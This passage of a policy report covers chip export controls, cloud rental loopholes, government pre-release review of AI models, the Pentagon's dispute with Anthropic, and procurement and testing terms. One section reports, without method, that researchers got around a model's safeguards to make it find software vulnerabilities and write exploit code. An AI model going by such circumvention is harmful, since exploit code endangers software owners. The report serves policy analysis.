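Suppliers have also weakened the controls through politics. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world, and Nvidia stood to lose a lot of business. The Trump administration abandoned it amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The companies' influence is hard to separate from the allies', since both opposed the rule.

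That influence can also fade quickly. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), linked the November 2026 rule to the controversy surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the bureau's own rule. That may mean the Commerce Department, which had argued for H200 sales ten months earlier, did not want the credit.

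### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have. An export ban works like a very high tariff on Nvidia's products in China. Local companies get guaranteed sales, which pay for factories and better designs. Their customers also have to move programs off CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. Once they have done that, China has less reason to return to Nvidia, and the United States has less leverage from withholding Nvidia's chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the H200 decision on similar grounds, saying that selling the chip under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

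Supporters reply that Chinese chipmakers are short of production capacity rather than customers. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) estimates that the January rule would let China buy up to 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, twice what its own factories could make in 2026, which implies Chinese output of about 450,000. At $30,000 a chip, ByteDance's $14 billion plan alone would have bought about 470,000. If one company wants as many chips as the whole country can make, Chinese chipmakers can sell everything they produce even if Nvidia is allowed in, and a ban mainly leaves Chinese AI developers with less computing power.

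On these figures, China could import 900,000 chips and make 450,000, so imports would take sales from Chinese chipmakers only if China wanted fewer than 1.35 million. Introl also says that controls have widened the gap in computing between the two countries. Introl sells data-centre services and is not a strong source, but its claim is consistent with Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity in July 2026.

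The figures are a poor guide to the longer run. Chinese capacity will grow, and at some point China's chipmakers will need the customers who turned to them because of the controls. How soon depends largely on whether they can get better machines, so controls on equipment may matter more than controls on chips. The long-run effect of American controls also depends on what China would do without them. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first rule.

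China's reaction to the H200 complicates the arguments both for and against American export controls. In December 2025, days after President Trump announced the sales, his AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). If the rejection was deliberate, the Chinese government wanted to protect its chipmakers from Nvidia even without American controls, and lifting those controls would do little to slow the chipmakers. But a government that turns down chips its companies badly need presumably also expects to replace them fairly soon.

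Changes in American policy make replacing Nvidia more attractive to Chinese companies. The policy has changed direction at least twice since early 2025, so a company that builds its systems around the H200 has to consider whether the United States will still allow its sale to China next year. A buyer that expects hold-up by a supplier has a similar reason to want to own the source of a part. The company might reasonably start moving off CUDA even while it can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants.

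The controls have probably reduced the computing available to Chinese developers so far, while giving them a stronger reason to stop relying on American chips. The reduction is already visible, but nobody can yet measure the second effect well.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in a data centre abroad. Export law mainly covers goods, software and technology that move from one place or owner to another, and renting a server doesn't move the chip. Introl reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which aims to close this gap.

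The November 2026 rule restricts much of the same activity without a new law, by regulating chip exports and transfers. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or later transfers it abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after it has the chips.

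A data centre can rent chips to its Chinese customers without a licence up to a limit of 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. That is about 760 H200s, which score about 15,800 each. At 40% of full speed, they would need more than a year to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

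The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, but a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips in each of many separate places. This would work reasonably well for answering users' questions, since each question can go to a different site, but poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The rule is therefore likely to slow Chinese companies' training more than their sales of AI services.

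Enforcement depends on what cloud companies know about their customers. They see who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but they don't normally look at what the customer is computing. A customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere, and the licence requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models, but Trump repealed it in January 2025. The conditions for H200 sales restore some checks by requiring Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and guard against remote use by others.

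The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. But it generally exempts American companies' data centres in those countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, so the control also strengthens American cloud companies' position abroad.

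Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals can be contested, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as a much closer check on sales to third-party data centres. The rule depends on those data centres wanting American chips. If Chinese chips become good enough for a data centre in Jakarta or São Paulo, the United States will lose most of its influence over whom that data centre serves.

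### Deciding which models come out

The EU regulates models by setting conditions on access to its market. Since August 2025, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models above the threshold of 10^25 operations must also test for serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover from August 2026.

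This works for any developer that wants European customers, wherever it is based. Officials know mainly what developers tell them, and a developer can delay a model's release in Europe or not release it there at all. Better training methods will also let some developers stay below the threshold with models as capable as those now above it.

Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so its government can act before a model is released. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other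 trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the action as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

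The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had lost the government's trust through its "recklessness" in responding (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

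Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the report is correct, the government was withholding a capability that anyone could get from a Chinese company.

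The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes this as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic's concessions also played a part. The company added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests than before. It promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. In 18 days, officials got more from Anthropic than the voluntary order had required of anyone.

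On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it had to wait until July for approval to launch the model broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the approvals amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but it accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos too. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

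The administration reportedly completed its framework for developers in early August but has not published it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. A British or European regulator that hopes to test a model before release may therefore depend on terms it can't read.

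The legal basis for these controls is also weak. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences through the June order without authority from Congress, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. The export directive avoided that problem by using an existing power, but it is unclear whether someone who uses a model on Anthropic's computers has received an export. No court decided this, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. The November chip rule then deleted the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, which was the government's only written control on weights, but the government kept the power it used in June.

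A closed model is easy to withdraw. Anthropic disabled its two models for every customer in the world within hours, while a government can't recall chips that way. But this works only when developers keep their models on their own or rented servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. After Moonshot published Kimi's weights, no order could have withdrawn the model from its existing users.

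Holding back an American model therefore delays access to its capabilities only until an open-weight model can do the same things, which takes three to ten months depending on the tests. A 30-day review uses between a tenth and a third of that time. The delay can be well worthwhile if companies spend the month fixing the software vulnerabilities the model has found, but it is much less useful for keeping a capability out of circulation permanently.

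### Why competition law reaches the most concentrated layers least

Competition authorities have been most active on cloud companies, phone software and AI partnerships, but concentration is highest in lithography, packaging and gallium. Akimitsu argues that the authorities' tools don't suit those markets. Regulators can use a merger review to stop two cloud companies from combining, but not to make a second company produce EUV machines or to demand records from a foreign state's refineries. Governments therefore turn to export controls and subsidies.

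Foreign ownership is a smaller obstacle than this suggests, at least for private companies. The EU fined Google. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. ASML is Dutch, so the European Commission has full authority over it.

The greater difficulty is that competition law mostly deals with what companies do to keep or extend their power, such as fixing prices or paying customers to shut out rivals. A company may lawfully hold a monopoly because it built something nobody else could. The Commission could order Google to end contracts that kept rival search engines off phones, but ending a contract would not produce a competitor to ASML, whose position rests on decades of engineering and a network of specialised suppliers. Ordering ASML to license its technology might eventually help,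 but a new maker would need years to learn to use it.

Nvidia is easier for governments to regulate than the layers above it. It is American, and regulators can challenge its acquisitions, its contracts and the way it sells chips with networking equipment. It gave up its purchase of the chip designer ARM in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal. Even so, ending an exclusive deal would not give a rival the packaging and memory it needs to make more chips.

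A government that relies on a monopoly for its export controls has little reason to weaken it. If five companies in five countries made EUV machines, chipmakers would probably pay less and be less vulnerable to a failure at any one supplier. But the Dutch and American governments would need the agreement of three or four others to keep the machines out of China.

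## What governments can secure as buyers

A ministry that buys AI today knows roughly as little about its future needs as IBM knew about the PC market when it signed with Microsoft in 1980. That year, David Collingridge described the general problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

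Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would sometimes be wrong and to prefer choices that are easy to reverse. A public buyer can follow this advice by asking for rights that look worthless at the volume it expects, just as the price cap and the buy-out right looked worthless to the computer maker.

Those rights are easiest to get before the buyer depends on the product. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, got a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 as well, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. Suppose an agency gives one of these products to 50,000 staff, and in the second year the supplier charges $20 a month per person. The agency would owe $12 million for that year, after paying $1 or less for the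 first, and by then it may be locked in.

### Terms worth asking for

In the 1960s the US military generally required a second source for its chips, so a firm that wanted military orders had to let a competitor make its design and share enough know-how for the two versions to be interchangeable. The military could demand this because it bought such a large share of them. According to John Tilton's 1971 study, *International Diffusion of Technology*, it bought essentially all the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1962, and 37% in 1968. No government buys anything like that share of AI.

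A second source also means something different for AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, which protects a ministry if one of those clouds fails but not if Anthropic stops supplying the model. Another developer's model protects against that, but the ministry has to retest all its work. An open-weight model is the closest equivalent to the military's second source.

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, so a fixed price cap would soon be out of date. It is probably better to tie the price to what the supplier charges similar customers. Many federal supply contracts have long required the seller to cut the government's price if it cuts the price for a comparable customer.

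American rules already cover some of the other terms. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which applies to AI contracts whose bidding opened from about October 2025. It requires agencies to guard against lock-in through contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models, and making pricing clear. Suppliers also need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its non-public data. An agency should ask for its prompts, usage records and test results as well as its documents, because it needs them to check a replacement.

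European buyers can use optional model contract clauses, which a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses require the supplier to cooperate with audits of whether the system meets the contract, and they specify who may use which data. But many governments buy AI through a contractor, and the right to audit the contractor may not extend to the company that trained the model.

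The last risk is that the supplier withdraws. A contract can require six months' notice, or let the buyer keep running the version it has. In June 2026, an order from the American government led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Neither term would have helped a foreign government then, because a contract can't oblige a company to break its own country's law. A government outside the United States therefore needs a fallback it can run on computers in its own territory.

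### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, quarrelled with Anthropic over a condition the department had accepted for about two years. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

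That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, which had more than 1.3 million users by the following May. The department now wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

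The department mainly argued that no private company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

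Despite fears of a remote shutdown, the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or change or switch off a copy of Claude once it is running on the department's systems. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government then argued that Anthropic could tamper with a future version.

Each side had something the other needed. Claude was the only AI that the department allowed in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or perhaps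 treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

The department's purchases alone gave it little power over Anthropic. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $50 million every six months, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The label was much more dangerous because it could drive away other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about it, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

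Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for the Defense Department and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban. They said contractors could use Claude for other work, and even as a tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

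The department had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
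| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the department |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The appeals court's majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't use old versions forever. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage on free speech, in which the judges pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it. The California judge, Rita Lin, relied instead on Michael's memorandum, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on his email telling Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to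 a deal, sent the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

The appeals court makes a good point about new versions, but it applies to every closed model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings its users can't inspect. So although the department got better terms by changing suppliers, it still has to trust whoever trains the next version. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

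The label under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling doesn't oblige anyone to buy from Anthropic, and it allows agencies to end their contracts by lawful means.

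By then the department had other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". In the announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department promised a design that "prevents AI vendor lock". In October Palantir's technology chief said that Claude had already been replaced with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells software to the department and had reason to make the change sound easy. Even if it was harder, replacing the only approved supplier took less than eight months.

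The department had only one approved supplier for classified work and no agreed plan for leaving it. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. A contract clause requiring six months of continued service would have secured the same help without a threat. Most governments couldn't credibly threaten an American company in this way.

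### Public computers and national models

A government can also reduce its dependence by owning some computing power. Britain spent £225 million (roughly $300 million) on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened fully in July 2025. If each chip does as much work as an H200 running at 40% of full speed, the whole machine could train a model to the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk in about 53 days, during which nobody else could use it. The same money would have paid for less than three days of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026.

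Switzerland has gone further and trained a national model. Two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training data and the methods, so any ministry can run Apertus and examine how they made it. But Apertus is far smaller than Moonshot's Kimi models and has been well behind the best models since its release.

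Matching the leading developers would cost far more than most governments would pay, and the cost would recur every year or so. A smaller programme can still train engineers who understand how models work, so that the government depends on its suppliers more for capacity than for knowledge. It also gives the government somewhere to run an open-weight model if a supplier withdraws, and a supplier that knows about this fallback has less leverage when negotiating the next contract.

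Governments with public computers still depend on chipmakers. Britain's Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia's chips, as does Alps, the Swiss machine used to train Apertus. If the United States restricted sales to Britain or Switzerland, the existing machines would keep working, but replacing them would be difficult.

### Testing models that belong to someone else

Regulators also depend on developers because they can't test a closed model unless its developer lets them. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested leading models before release through voluntary agreements. Its American counterpart signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. A developer that dislikes the results can offer less access next time, which gives testers a reason to be tactful.

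The amount of access testers get is as important as getting access at all. If they try 300 times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeed, they can be 95% confident only that it happens in less than about 1% of attempts. To lower that limit to 0.01%, they need about 30,000 attempts without a success. A developer that limits the number of requests, or allows only a week of testing, therefore makes the results less reassuring. Testers may also need a version without the usual safeguards, which only the developer can provide, to learn what the model could do if somebody got around those safeguards.

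The EU has a legal right to access AI models, while Britain and the United States have relied mostly on agreements. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. This right is most useful for models already on sale in Europe and does little to help officials test a model months before its release.

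As a customer, the Pentagon had better access to Claude than most regulators. It received its own copies, and it and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. Anthropic did not supervise the tests and could not see the department's prompts. Other governments could make similar testing a condition of large purchases and share the results with their regulators. They would probably have to buy together to get these terms, since a single health ministry's contract is worth even less to a leading developer than the Pentagon's was.
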